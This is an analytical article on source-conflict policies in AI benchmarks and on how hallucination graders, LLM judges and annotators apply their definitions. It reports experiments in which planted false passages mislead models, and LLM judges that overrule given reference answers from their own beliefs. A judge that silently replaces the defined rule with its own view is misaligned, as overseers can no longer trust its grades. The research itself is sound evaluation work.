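Suppose a model learned in training that a museum closes at 6 p.m. on Sundays, but a leaflet in its prompt gives 5 p.m. The grader needs a conflict policy to decide which answer to accept. Benchmark designers often leave that policy out of the prompt, and models often fail to follow it even when it is included.

### Three kinds of conflict

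*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) uses three categories of conflict from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues. The museum case is a context–memory conflict, where text in the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, two texts in the prompt contradict each other, as when the leaflet gives 5 p.m. and the museum's website gives 4 p.m. In an intra-memory conflict, the model gives different answers to different wordings of the same question. Kim and colleagues' rephrasing test exposes this inconsistency.

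No ranking of sources can settle an intra-memory conflict, because the model's memory is the only source. These conflicts also complicate the other cases, since a document can contradict a model's belief only if the model has a settled one. For each of about 13,700 questions, Sun and colleagues asked models, in several wordings, to confirm or reject each of two rival answers. Mistral-7B consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other on about 2,900 questions, while OLMo2-7B, another small open model, did so on fewer than 200. Some of the inconsistency may come from models agreeing with whatever answer the user proposes. Even so, a researcher who treats a single closed-book answer as the model's belief will probably mistake some guesses for knowledge.

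### Candidate rules

| Rule | Tasks it suits | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The context wins | Summaries, questions about a contract, fiction, hypotheticals | The text is false and the user wants the truth |
| Real-world facts win | General questions, fact-checking | The grader's own facts are outdated or disputed |
| The newest source wins | Prices, running totals, holders of an office | The newest page is careless, or repeats old figures under a new date |
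| The most reliable source wins | Medicine, law | Experts disagree about the ranking |
| Report the disagreement | Matters of opinion, unsettled research | One side is plainly mistaken |
| Abstain | High-stakes decisions where nothing favors either source | The evidence does settle the question |

Some systems choose a rule based on the type of conflict. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a program that first classifies the conflict. If documents make contradictory factual claims, a language model scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency, and the program ranks the documents. If the documents come from different periods, the program favors the latest and notes what has changed. If they express opinions, it presents every opinion with its source.

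Two sensible rules for resolving conflicts can give the same answer opposite grades. In an example from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for company search systems, a memo schedules an event for October 28 and a website notice moves it to October 29. The grader gives 0 to an answer that mentions only October 28 and 1 to an answer that reports both dates. An answer of only "October 29" would give the user the current date and be correct under a rule that prefers the newest source, but it would apparently also score 0, because the grader rewards only answers that report the conflict.

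### Should the context always win?

The best argument for letting the context win is that it often contains information the model couldn't have learned in training. Sun and colleagues point out that users often supply facts newer than the training data. Other sources, such as a company's handbook, may be private. A customer-service model that answered from an older refund policy in its training data, instead of the current one in its context, would misinform customers. Compliance with the rule is also easy to grade, and the rule lets people work with fiction and hypotheticals.

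*Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) uses a strict version of the rule in a prompt that declares the supplied context authoritative and tells the model not to add disclaimers such as "in reality...". That makes sense for an exercise about an invented legal system, but if the supplied text were mistaken, the same instruction would stop the model from giving a warning the user needs.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how much the rule reduces accuracy when a document is false. They took questions with a supporting passage and edited one statement so that the passage supported a wrong answer, such as the game series *Uncharted* instead of *Tomb Raider*. The "strict" prompt told models to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while the "soft" prompt let prior knowledge override them. The table shows how often each model adopted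 the false answer on questions it had answered correctly without any document, averaged over three positions of the edited statement in the passage.

| Model | Strict: documents win | Soft: own knowledge may win |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Search-R1, a model trained to use search | 49.6% | 41.3% |

Across fifteen systems, the strict prompt raised the average rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. It brought little benefit. When the passages were accurate, average accuracy on this dataset differed by half a point or less between the prompts in each group of models, probably because models that lacked the answer took it from the passage under either prompt.

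Zhou and colleagues call these figures "misleading rates", but under the strict prompt they also measure compliance. GPT-5.6 was instructed to believe the documents even when they looked wrong, but gave the document's answer only about a fifth of the time. A grader applying the prompt's rule would count that fifth as correct and most of the other answers as failures to follow instructions.

A prompt can also set a precedence rule implicitly. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) compared a baseline prompt, which tells the model to give whichever answer it believes, with a prompt called "Verify", which tells the model to check whether a passage is sufficient and trustworthy and, if so, to answer from it. On 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs, each with a false passage, Verify raised the share of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from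 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1. The false passages were fluent and consistent, so they would pass a check for coherence, and the prompt then told the model to answer from them.

One question was about the caucus that US Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under the baseline prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whether the passage was true or false. Under Verify, it declined to answer when the passage was true and gave the planted answer, "Freedom First Caucus", when the passage was false.

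Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that gave the passage precedence without asking for a check, to separate the effects of the two instructions. They used 902 questions about events after the training cutoffs. The table shows the share of answers that adopted the false claim.

| Model | Baseline | Passage first, no check | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 96.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
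| o4-mini | 82.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% |

The Precedence prompt raised adoption in all five models that received every prompt, and the Verify prompt lowered it again, though only slightly for o4-mini. The prompts differ in other wording too, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate either effect. High adoption was reasonable here, because the news reports were plausible and the models could answer at most 10% of questions about these later events without a passage.

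Another prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. On the earlier events, GPT-5.1 had switched from a correct answer to the false one on 552 questions under Verify, and with the new prompt it answered 546 of them correctly. Accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of the baseline. On the later events, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers, because it had little knowledge of them.

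*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes replacing a fixed rule with an explicit prior, a stated estimate of how far to trust the context, and combining it with a learned confidence in each fact the model recalls. A simple calculation illustrates why both numbers matter. Suppose a document is right 90% of the time and a model 60% of the time, independently. If they disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the document is

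> (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 86%.

If the model were right 95% of the time, the chance that the document is right would fall to about 32%. The same document should therefore override one model's answer but not a more accurate model's. The prior has to be estimated from real documents, because the researchers in the two experiments falsified the passages on purpose.

### CONFLICTS: a different rule for each kind of disagreement

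*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 queries with an average of 9.2 real search results each. Every query belongs to one of five categories, and each category has its own expected behavior.

| Category | Queries | Example | Expected behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without raising doubts |
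| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarize the different views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the newest figure, with older ones optional |
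| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source |

The queries came from existing datasets whose questions tend to produce conflicts, including FreshQA. Two annotators with linguistic expertise read the results for each query and independently chose a category. They resolved disagreements by discussion, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. For queries with a single right answer, the annotators also wrote down that answer. They could see what Gemini 1.5 Pro had answered from each result separately, but were told to treat these answers only as hints.

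The difference between complementary and conflicting answers is subtle, and annotators had to decide whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. For example, sources that disagree about whether buses are faster are compatible if they describe different cities. The misinformation label may also cover honest mistakes. In the *Prison Break* example, the "inaccurate" source gives May 30, 2017 as the release date, but another source gives that as the date of the season's last episode, so the error looks more like a mix-up than a deception.

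Only five queries fell into this category, but that doesn't establish that false documents are rare in ordinary search. Cattan and colleagues caution that they selected the queries, so the counts don't measure how common each type of conflict is in practice. They also used only the top results from Google, which tries to demote unreliable pages.

The experiment compared four prompts. The first, the standard prompt, contained only the query and the search results. The second also described the five categories and asked the model to pick one while answering. The third split this into two steps, with the model picking a category and then answering. The fourth told the model the correct category. An LLM judge, which agreed with human graders on 89 of 100 examples, decided whether each answer showed the expected behavior.

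| Model | Standard | Categories described | Two steps | Told the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4% | 76.2% | 71.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2% | 68.3% | 67.5% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 70.0% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 68.3% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 89.3% |

Telling models the category raised their scores by 21 to 28 points. They could evidently produce the expected kind of answer but often didn't recognize which kind the query called for. When asked only to name the category, the five models tested were right 53% to 65% of the time. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well recognize the categories better.

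Most of the difficulty was with conflicting opinions. With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as expected on 36.2% of these queries. It usually failed because it gave one view or clearly favored one. When the prompt stated the category, the model reached 87.9%. The two-step prompt, which had the model reason about conflict, slightly lowered its score on queries with no conflict, from 78.4% to 74.7%.

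### One query under three rules

For the query about same-sex marriage, one search result gives 37 countries, another gives 38, and a third lists 32 by 2022 and three more since, or 35 in total. Cattan and colleagues attribute the differences to the pages' dates. The total has been rising, so 38 is presumably the newest figure.

| Answer | The newest source wins | Report the disagreement | Any supplied source will do |
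|---|---|---|---|
| "38" | Right | Wrong: omits the other figures | Right |
| "35" | Wrong: out of date | Wrong: omits the other figures | Right |
| "Sources disagree: 35, 37 or 38" | Wrong: treats a change over time as a dispute | Right | Right |
| "38, though older pages give 35 or 37" | Right | Right | Right |

CONFLICTS applies the first rule. "The context wins" doesn't settle which figure is correct, because all three are in the context. Unless the designer also ranks the documents, it becomes in practice the permissive rule in the last column. If another country had legalized same-sex marriage after the newest page appeared, a grader who went by real-world facts would reject "38" too.

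The answer "Sources disagree: 35, 37 or 38" contains no false statement, since the sources do disagree, but CONFLICTS would mark it down for its presentation. Cattan and colleagues describe expected behavior as a matter of response style and score it separately from whether an answer includes the correct fact. With the standard prompt, models included the correct fact 87% to 92% of the time. A low score for expected behavior therefore does not mean a high hallucination rate, though the two are easy to confuse when a conflict policy dictates how to phrase an answer.

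### When the benchmark wants a verdict

When research findings conflict, the correct response in Cattan and colleagues' CONFLICTS is a neutral summary, but in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) it is a decision. Each of the latter's 3,602 questions comes with two to four abstracts of medical papers. In 780 cases, the findings conflict and the abstracts don't explain why. The model must then commit to the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings as limitations. For example, some studies of rats report that the hormone ANP stimulates renin, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure, and others report that it inhibits renin. The reference answer is that ANP inhibits renin, so a neutral summary would fail.

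Eight models from 2025 and 2026 did badly on these questions, and telling them the rule helped less than it had in CONFLICTS. With the category and the rule in the prompt, the share of answers that took the required action rose from 6.3% to 17.1% on average. Agreement with the reference conclusion rose by only 0.9 points and ranged from 4.1% to 33.9% across models. Of the answers that still disagreed with the reference, 69% gave no preferred conclusion. When pressed to choose, the models also contradicted themselves more often and strayed further from the abstracts.

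Some of the remaining failures may be faults of the benchmark, because a committed answer that supports the conclusion of the "wrong" paper may reflect a difference of scientific opinion. Reviewers chose the reference answer by weighing the evidence in the abstracts, for example by ranking randomized trials above preliminary studies. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of the eight models, 42% of the failures were conclusions that one of the supplied papers supported but the reviewers had not chosen. Zhang and colleagues concede that other interpretations can have partial support.

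### Can models follow a rule about sources?

*Task Matters* tests compliance more cleanly because it puts the same conflict into tasks with different rules. Sun and colleagues found questions that a model answered consistently, then paired each with a passage that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model answers that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

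In another example, the question is what most residents of the Indian village of Kodimunai do for a living. The model's answer from memory is fishing, while the passage lists jobs in IT, medicine and engineering. The right choice is IT, medicine and engineering if the task is to use only the passage, fishing if the task is to use only memory, and both if the task is to combine the two.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had trouble with both single-source rules. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate if the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than if the passage matched them. When told to use only its memory, it scored 89.2% if the passage matched its beliefs, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted them, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible.

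GPT-5.2 therefore has no simple bias toward either what it learned in training or the passage. Each interfered when the model was supposed to ignore it. Plausible falsehoods were much harder to disregard than absurd ones. These results help explain why some earlier researchers concluded that models stick to what they learned in training, while others found that coherent text easily overrides it. Those researchers had mostly studied question answering from a passage, where only one kind of failure counts as an error. Conflict made little difference when the task was merely to copy a sentence from the passage.

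The memory-only scores measure how well models follow instructions, not whether their answers are true. Many of the questions have two defensible answers, and Sun and colleagues count whichever one the model originally preferred as correct. A model that changed its answer after reading a good passage would lose points, even though changing it would be the right thing to do in most conversations.

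Forceful wording did not reliably help. Sun and colleagues tested "Try to answer based on...", a neutral version, and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use..." on two small models. Mistral-7B's average score rose from 45.7% with the weakest wording to 49.5% with the strongest, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2% to 30.8%. The differences between types of passage remained.

The combined task was even harder for the five open models. When given a plausible contradiction, they selected exactly the two expected answers at most 2.1% of the time. But the prompt's instructions were to combine their knowledge with a source that "is not always reliable" and list all the correct choices. They didn't require the models to include an answer they thought was wrong, so a model that rejected the passage and chose only its own answer had arguably complied. In a related task with two conflicting passages, the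 instructions did require an answer that reflected both, even if they contradicted each other. Four of these models still selected both answers at most 1.3% of the time, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation.

LLM judges face the same problem, because the reference answer they have to apply may conflict with what they learned in training. In one case, a passage claimed that people can treat a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, the reference answer was "yes", and the model under test repeated the passage. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rejected the answer as dangerous. Many users would agree with that decision, but the benchmark's rule was to follow the passage. On 50 answers, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human graders and 0.90 between the humans. The sample is small, but a judge that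 makes this kind of error will tend to penalize models for being faithful to false text.

### Is it fair to grade a model on a rule it never saw?

The task often implies which source should win. Someone who asks for a summary of an article doesn't need to add that the article outranks everything else.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) studies conflicts where nothing implies which source should win. Some agents receive both stored notes about a user and "skill" files, in which a developer sets out standard procedures. In one of the 52 scenarios, the notes record that the user deploys software to one server, the skill file requires another, and the user asks the agent to deploy without naming a server. Pandey argues that there is no right answer to score, so the benchmark records only which source the agent followed. Without a stated rule, agents followed the skill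 file in 28% to 97% of decided cases, depending on the model and the type of conflict. On factual and procedural conflicts, all three models followed the skill file more often when it was placed closer to the user's request. Counting either choice as a hallucination would therefore penalize models partly for the order in which they received the sources.

CONFLICTS falls between these cases. Its expected behaviors approximate what a thoughtful person would do, and ordinary users rarely state a policy, so recognizing the right one is a useful skill to test. A benchmark that always stated the rule would measure only whether models follow instructions. It makes sense to test models with and without the rule stated, as Cattan and colleagues did. Their models improved greatly when told the category, which suggests that they had mostly misjudged what the situation called for. The small gain in agreement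 on the biomedical questions suggests that not knowing the rule was a minor part of the problem there.

Grading against a rule that contradicts the prompt is harder to defend. Lai and Huang graded against the factual answer even when the prompt gave the passage priority. This is a legitimate way to test prompts, because it measures how much harm an instruction does when the passage is false, but it would be an unfair way to rank models, because the model that followed the prompt most closely would rank last.

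Readers always need to know the conflict policy to interpret the labels, as Liu and colleagues argue. Whether the model should be told the policy too depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test judgment or obedience.

### Who should set the rule?

Lai and Huang advise developers to treat passage priority as a design decision. An application's developer is usually best placed to make it, because a company knows whether its handbook is current and a model has no reliable way to determine this. A benchmark meant to predict the application's behavior should therefore use the company's policy, even if another policy would produce more true answers to general questions. In medicine, clinicians should rank the sources, and the benchmark's designer should report how often they disagreed.

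Pandey's results suggest that developers can't rely on a one-sentence instruction to settle every source conflict. When he added a directive that skill files take "absolute and total precedence" over notes about the user, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, followed the skill file in every decided factual conflict. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 41%, slightly less than without the directive.

The directive also affected conflicts about permission, which a developer might not intend. For instance, a user's notes might forbid database migrations without approval while the skill file said to run them immediately. Without the directive, GPT-OSS-20B followed the skill file in 28% of these cases and usually declined to act. With it, the model followed the file in 90%, although the directive didn't mention permissions or safety. Pandey argues that the more restrictive instruction is the safer default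 for irreversible actions, because an agent can carry out a delayed action later but often can't undo a completed one. On that view, a developer can reasonably decide which server address is current, but a general rule about precedence shouldn't override a user's explicit prohibition.

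## Do graders apply the benchmark's definition?

Even when a benchmark precisely defines its source of truth and how to resolve conflicts between sources, its labels can follow different rules, because a person or program has to apply the definition to thousands of answers. Few definitions cover every step of grading a long answer, in which the grader typically splits the text into claims, drops those that nobody could check, looks up the rest, and combines the verdicts into a label or score.

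### One sentence, three scores

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, give the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, not a food critic. A score that measures the share of claims that are true, as FActScore does, depends on how the grader splits the sentence into claims.

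| Extracted claims | True claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| He was a French mathematician; he was a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| He was French; a mathematician; a philosopher; a food critic | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| He was a mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |

A rule that flags any text with a false claim would treat the first two splits alike but miss both errors under the third. A splitter can also add errors. Another split in the paper includes "Charles Babbage was a dancer", a false claim that would count against a model that never wrote it.

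Wanner and colleagues tested seven methods of splitting text into claims on the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. Across methods, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of the spread in scores comes from one method, which built claims from a grammatical parse and turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". The other six averaged between 33.0% and 35.3%, so reasonable splitting methods may differ little on average. But the parse-based method changed the ranking of models, placing GPT-4 third, while the other six placed it first.

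Claims that an extractor misses may be harder to notice than bad claims it returns. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, three extractors returned 739, 923 and 2,464 claims. About 87% to 89% of each extractor's claims were good, but the extractors found only 54% to 76% of the claims on a reference list. Splitting claims more finely doesn't always help, because a fragment can lose the context needed to check it. *TriQua* (2026) instead proposes partial credit, so that a wrong year doesn't fail an otherwise correct claim. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes an extractor that copies claims word for word, because a paraphrase might correct the error the grader is looking for.

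### What counts as checkable, and how verdicts combine

Some sentences contain nothing to check. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator read 25 summaries from each of four datasets and set aside unclear sentences and fragments, which made up 2.4% of the sentences in one dataset and 54.1% in another. Other sentences become uncheckable when the splitter removes them from their context. *Verifying the Verifiers* used a language model to screen statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and discarded about 42%, including "This is not considered overpopulation", where it was unclear what "this" referred to.

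*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that SAFE's relevance check discards many verifiable claims. If those claims are false, discarding them improves the model's score.

Rules for combining the verdicts on individual claims also differ. FActScore counts unverifiable claims as errors. *JointCQ* (2025) does not count them as hallucinations, but it labels a whole response a hallucination if any claim in it is false. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) uses a third rule, F1@K, which also rewards an answer for containing enough supported claims.

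### Why "X is likely" is not "X"

If an extractor turns "Babbage was probably French" into "Babbage was French", the grader treats a tentative claim as a certain one. Liu and colleagues want extraction to preserve such hedges, but their definition covers a hedged claim only if it is falsifiable, such as "X is 70% likely". One false claim doesn't show that the model was wrong to say 70%, so a grader would have to collect many claims made at 70% and count how many were true.

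Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, avoided the problem by telling the model not to hedge, because a checker can miss errors in hedged wording. That makes every claim easier to grade, but the resulting error rate was measured on a model that wasn't allowed to express doubt.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

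An LLM judge may grade from its own knowledge even when given a short answer and a reference to compare it with. Sun and colleagues saw GPT-4o do this with the passage about treating toothache with motor oil. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically by replacing reference answers with false ones.

About 3,450 questions came from four sets: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and FreshQA. Each question had two sentence-length answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the false replacement. Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families graded both answers against both references, using the grading prompt from SimpleQA. A judge that follows instructions should accept the answer that matches the reference it is given and reject the other.

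The replacements were of two main kinds. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same broad type from the same dataset. For example, the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, for example that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The team kept a plausible swap only if all thirteen judges considered it false.

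Lee and colleagues measure the accuracy gap, which is a judge's accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the swapped ones. A gap near zero means the swap barely changed the judge's accuracy. The table shows some results for random swaps on SciQ, where the gaps were generally largest. The last two columns break down the grades under the swapped references.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the matching answer | Rejected the original answer |
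|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, including 86% of those that matched the reference it had been given, so it wasn't guessing. Llama 3.3 70B scored below the 50% expected from guessing because it often accepted the real-world answer even though the reference contradicted it. The two small Qwen models had similar accuracy, but the standard version rejected most answers while the reasoning version accepted most.

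The gaps were smaller elsewhere. GPT-4o's gap was 48.7 points for random swaps on SciQ, 22.0 for plausible swaps on SciQ and 27.1 for random swaps on PopQA. Lee and colleagues think SciQ is hardest because models have learned stable scientific facts well. In support, they found small gaps for FreshQA questions whose answers change quickly. They also found larger gaps when the replacement was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than an obscure one.

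### Is it really the judge's own belief?

As a control, Lee and colleagues selected questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared. They conclude that the judges can follow the grading procedure but depart from it when the reference contradicts the answer they would give.

The control leaves some room for doubt. A judge's own answer is normally a sensible reply to the question, so using it as the reference removes the absurdity of a random replacement as well as the conflict with the judge's belief. And if only belief mattered, the judges should have done worse with the original references, which in this control contradicted their answers. Perhaps their beliefs on these questions were weak, since they had usually got them wrong. The plausible swaps are better evidence, because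 they make sense as answers and GPT-4o still lost 22 points on SciQ.

Lee and colleagues also argue that more capable models don't solve the problem, which they call a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their results support the claim about capability if it is measured by parameter count. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap grew from 42 points for Qwen2.5 7B to 49 for the 32B version and 58 for the 72B version. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the standard version, but the 4B reasoning version still lost 40, so reasoning alone wasn't enough. The failure therefore looks like a common weakness of judges from 2024 and early 2025 that GPT-5, the strongest of the thirteen, had mostly overcome. It still matters for existing benchmarks because many of their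 published scores come from judges such as GPT-4o.

Prompting helped GPT-4o only partly. An instruction to rely solely on the reference reduced its SciQ gap for random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step raised that gap to 66.2 but reduced the gap for plausible swaps. In one case, the swapped reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the graded answer matched it. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong because the enemy should be Shere Khan, and marked the answer incorrect.

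### From artificial swaps to ordinary grading

Tests with swapped references show how a judge handles a conflict between the reference and its training data, but not how often such conflicts occur. Real answer keys are mostly right, and nearly all the judges scored above 90% with the original references. Some swapped answers, such as 126 University of California campuses, would never appear in a real key. The results matter most for benchmarks that deliberately depart from common knowledge, such as tests with fictional or altered facts, and for keys newer than the judge's training data. When a key is wrong, a judge that ignores it may produce a more accurate label, but not the one the benchmark defines.

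The cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues shows that a judge can fail even when its references are genuine. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, and the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, checked each claim against retrieved guideline text. Across repeated runs, the judge flagged 606 claims as contradicted. The researchers reviewed all of them, and a physician confirmed the ones the researchers considered real hallucinations.

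| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| An error by the checker | 235 | 39% |
| A deviation from another source | 50 | 8% |
| A mismatch between versions of a guideline | 37 | 6% |

Only about half of the claims the checker flagged were hallucinations. The last two rows, 14% of the total, are disputes about which source or edition counts, so a better checker wouldn't settle them without a clearer rule. Claims the checker accepted were much more reliable. Based on the physician's blind review of 100, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. A second model that judged the checker's decisions agreed with them only moderately (kappa = 0.505).

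### How well do people agree?

Human labels are the usual standard for testing judges, but annotators disagree too. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had two annotators mark each of nearly 18,000 responses written from supplied material. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and on 78.8% of the marked passages. If each annotator flagged 43% of responses, the overall rate in the dataset, they would agree on about 51% of responses by chance, and 91.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.83.

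Agreement was lower in *FaithBench*, whose eleven annotators could call an unsupported addition "benign" if readers would welcome it, or "questionable" if opinions might differ. Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.748 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted content, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. These figures come from after a round of discussion; when the annotators first worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.46 among three annotators for another set of answers based on documents.

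These numbers aren't directly comparable. FaithBench uses summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, and those are presumably hard for people too. At the other extreme, *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.92 for Arabic questions, but its reviewers had the reference answers and were checking labels that experts had already assigned, which is easier than arriving at the same labels independently.

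*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) traces much of the disagreement to the usual instructions, which don't specify how much outside knowledge a reader may be assumed to have. In one of its examples, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary credits him with six Masters titles. An annotator who knows that Masters champions receive a green jacket will consider the summary supported, while one who doesn't will consider it invented, though neither has misread the article.

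Ding and colleagues found similar cases in FaithBench. One passage describes a shortlist from the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary dates it to 2014. All the FaithBench annotators accepted this, although the year can't be worked out from the passage alone. Such cases show that the lack of a rule about common knowledge can change labels, but not how much of the overall disagreement it explains. *Verifying the Verifiers* classifies 159 of 1,749 benchmark examples as ambiguous and another 117 as mislabeled. It attributes 20% of the ambiguous examples mainly to outside knowledge, 38% to incomplete or indirect documents, and 30% to vague wording. A rule about common knowledge would help with the first group and perhaps some of the second.

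Niu and colleagues state in RAGTruth that a detail the supplied material doesn't mention counts as a hallucination even if it may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Annotators also flag these details separately, so anyone who prefers a more lenient definition can remove them. Having an explicit rule may be one reason for the annotators' high agreement.

### Clean of which error?

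A label of "no hallucination" may rule out only one kind of error. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) combined six datasets to test judges on five error types separately. They point out that an item marked clean for the target type may still contain another. For instance, a response that agrees with its source may contradict itself or ignore an instruction. If a judge flags it for that reason, the flag counts as a false alarm even though the fault is real. Their prompts name the target error to reduce this risk, but a benchmark whose only question is "Is there a hallucination?" can't distinguish such flags from actual false alarms.

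Accuracy alone also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. On 2,675 RAGTruth responses, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and a cheaper model called pplx had almost identical balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hallucinated and clean items. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the clean ones, while pplx missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. At these error rates, GPT-6 Sol would flag about 52% of the responses and pplx about 26%, whereas human annotators found hallucinations in 35%. Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real hallucinations that the annotators missed, but confirming this would require checking them.

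### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to score answers with a fixed rule. A program that compares each answer with a list of accepted strings can't override the list with outside knowledge, takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It works for dates, names and package indexes. But it fails on sentence-length answers, where "ten campuses" and "10 UC schools" should both pass, so a designer who relies on it has to restrict the questions or the format of the answers.

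Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), majority votes of three and four models reached balanced accuracies of 80.7% and 80.2% on FaithBench, while OpenAI's o3-mini alone reached 84.0%. Two weaker judges can outvote a better one. Voting also can't correct a mistaken belief that most judges share, which is the problem the swapped references exposed.

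Liu, Xue and colleagues got better results from a cascade, in which the strongest of three cheap models grades each item unless its confidence is low, in which case it passes the item on. For three of the five error types, the cascade improved on the best single cheap model by 1.9 to 3.3 points and matched or beat GPT-6 Sol at 1% to 3% of its cost. These gains are somewhat overstated because the team chose the confidence settings on the test items. The savings matter mainly at scale, since grading all 2,675 RAGTruth responses with GPT-6 Sol cost only about $11.

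Publishing the extracted claims, with the evidence and verdict for each, lets other researchers find a missing claim, a dropped "probably" or a wrong lookup, and regrade the answers under another rule. It doesn't by itself make the labels more accurate. Masimov and colleagues kept such a record, which made their audit possible. The whole project cost $51.82, but someone still had to read 606 claims. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any extracted claim that the original sentence doesn't support. In their experiments, this check took 250 GPU hours, compared with 450 for computing the FActScores.

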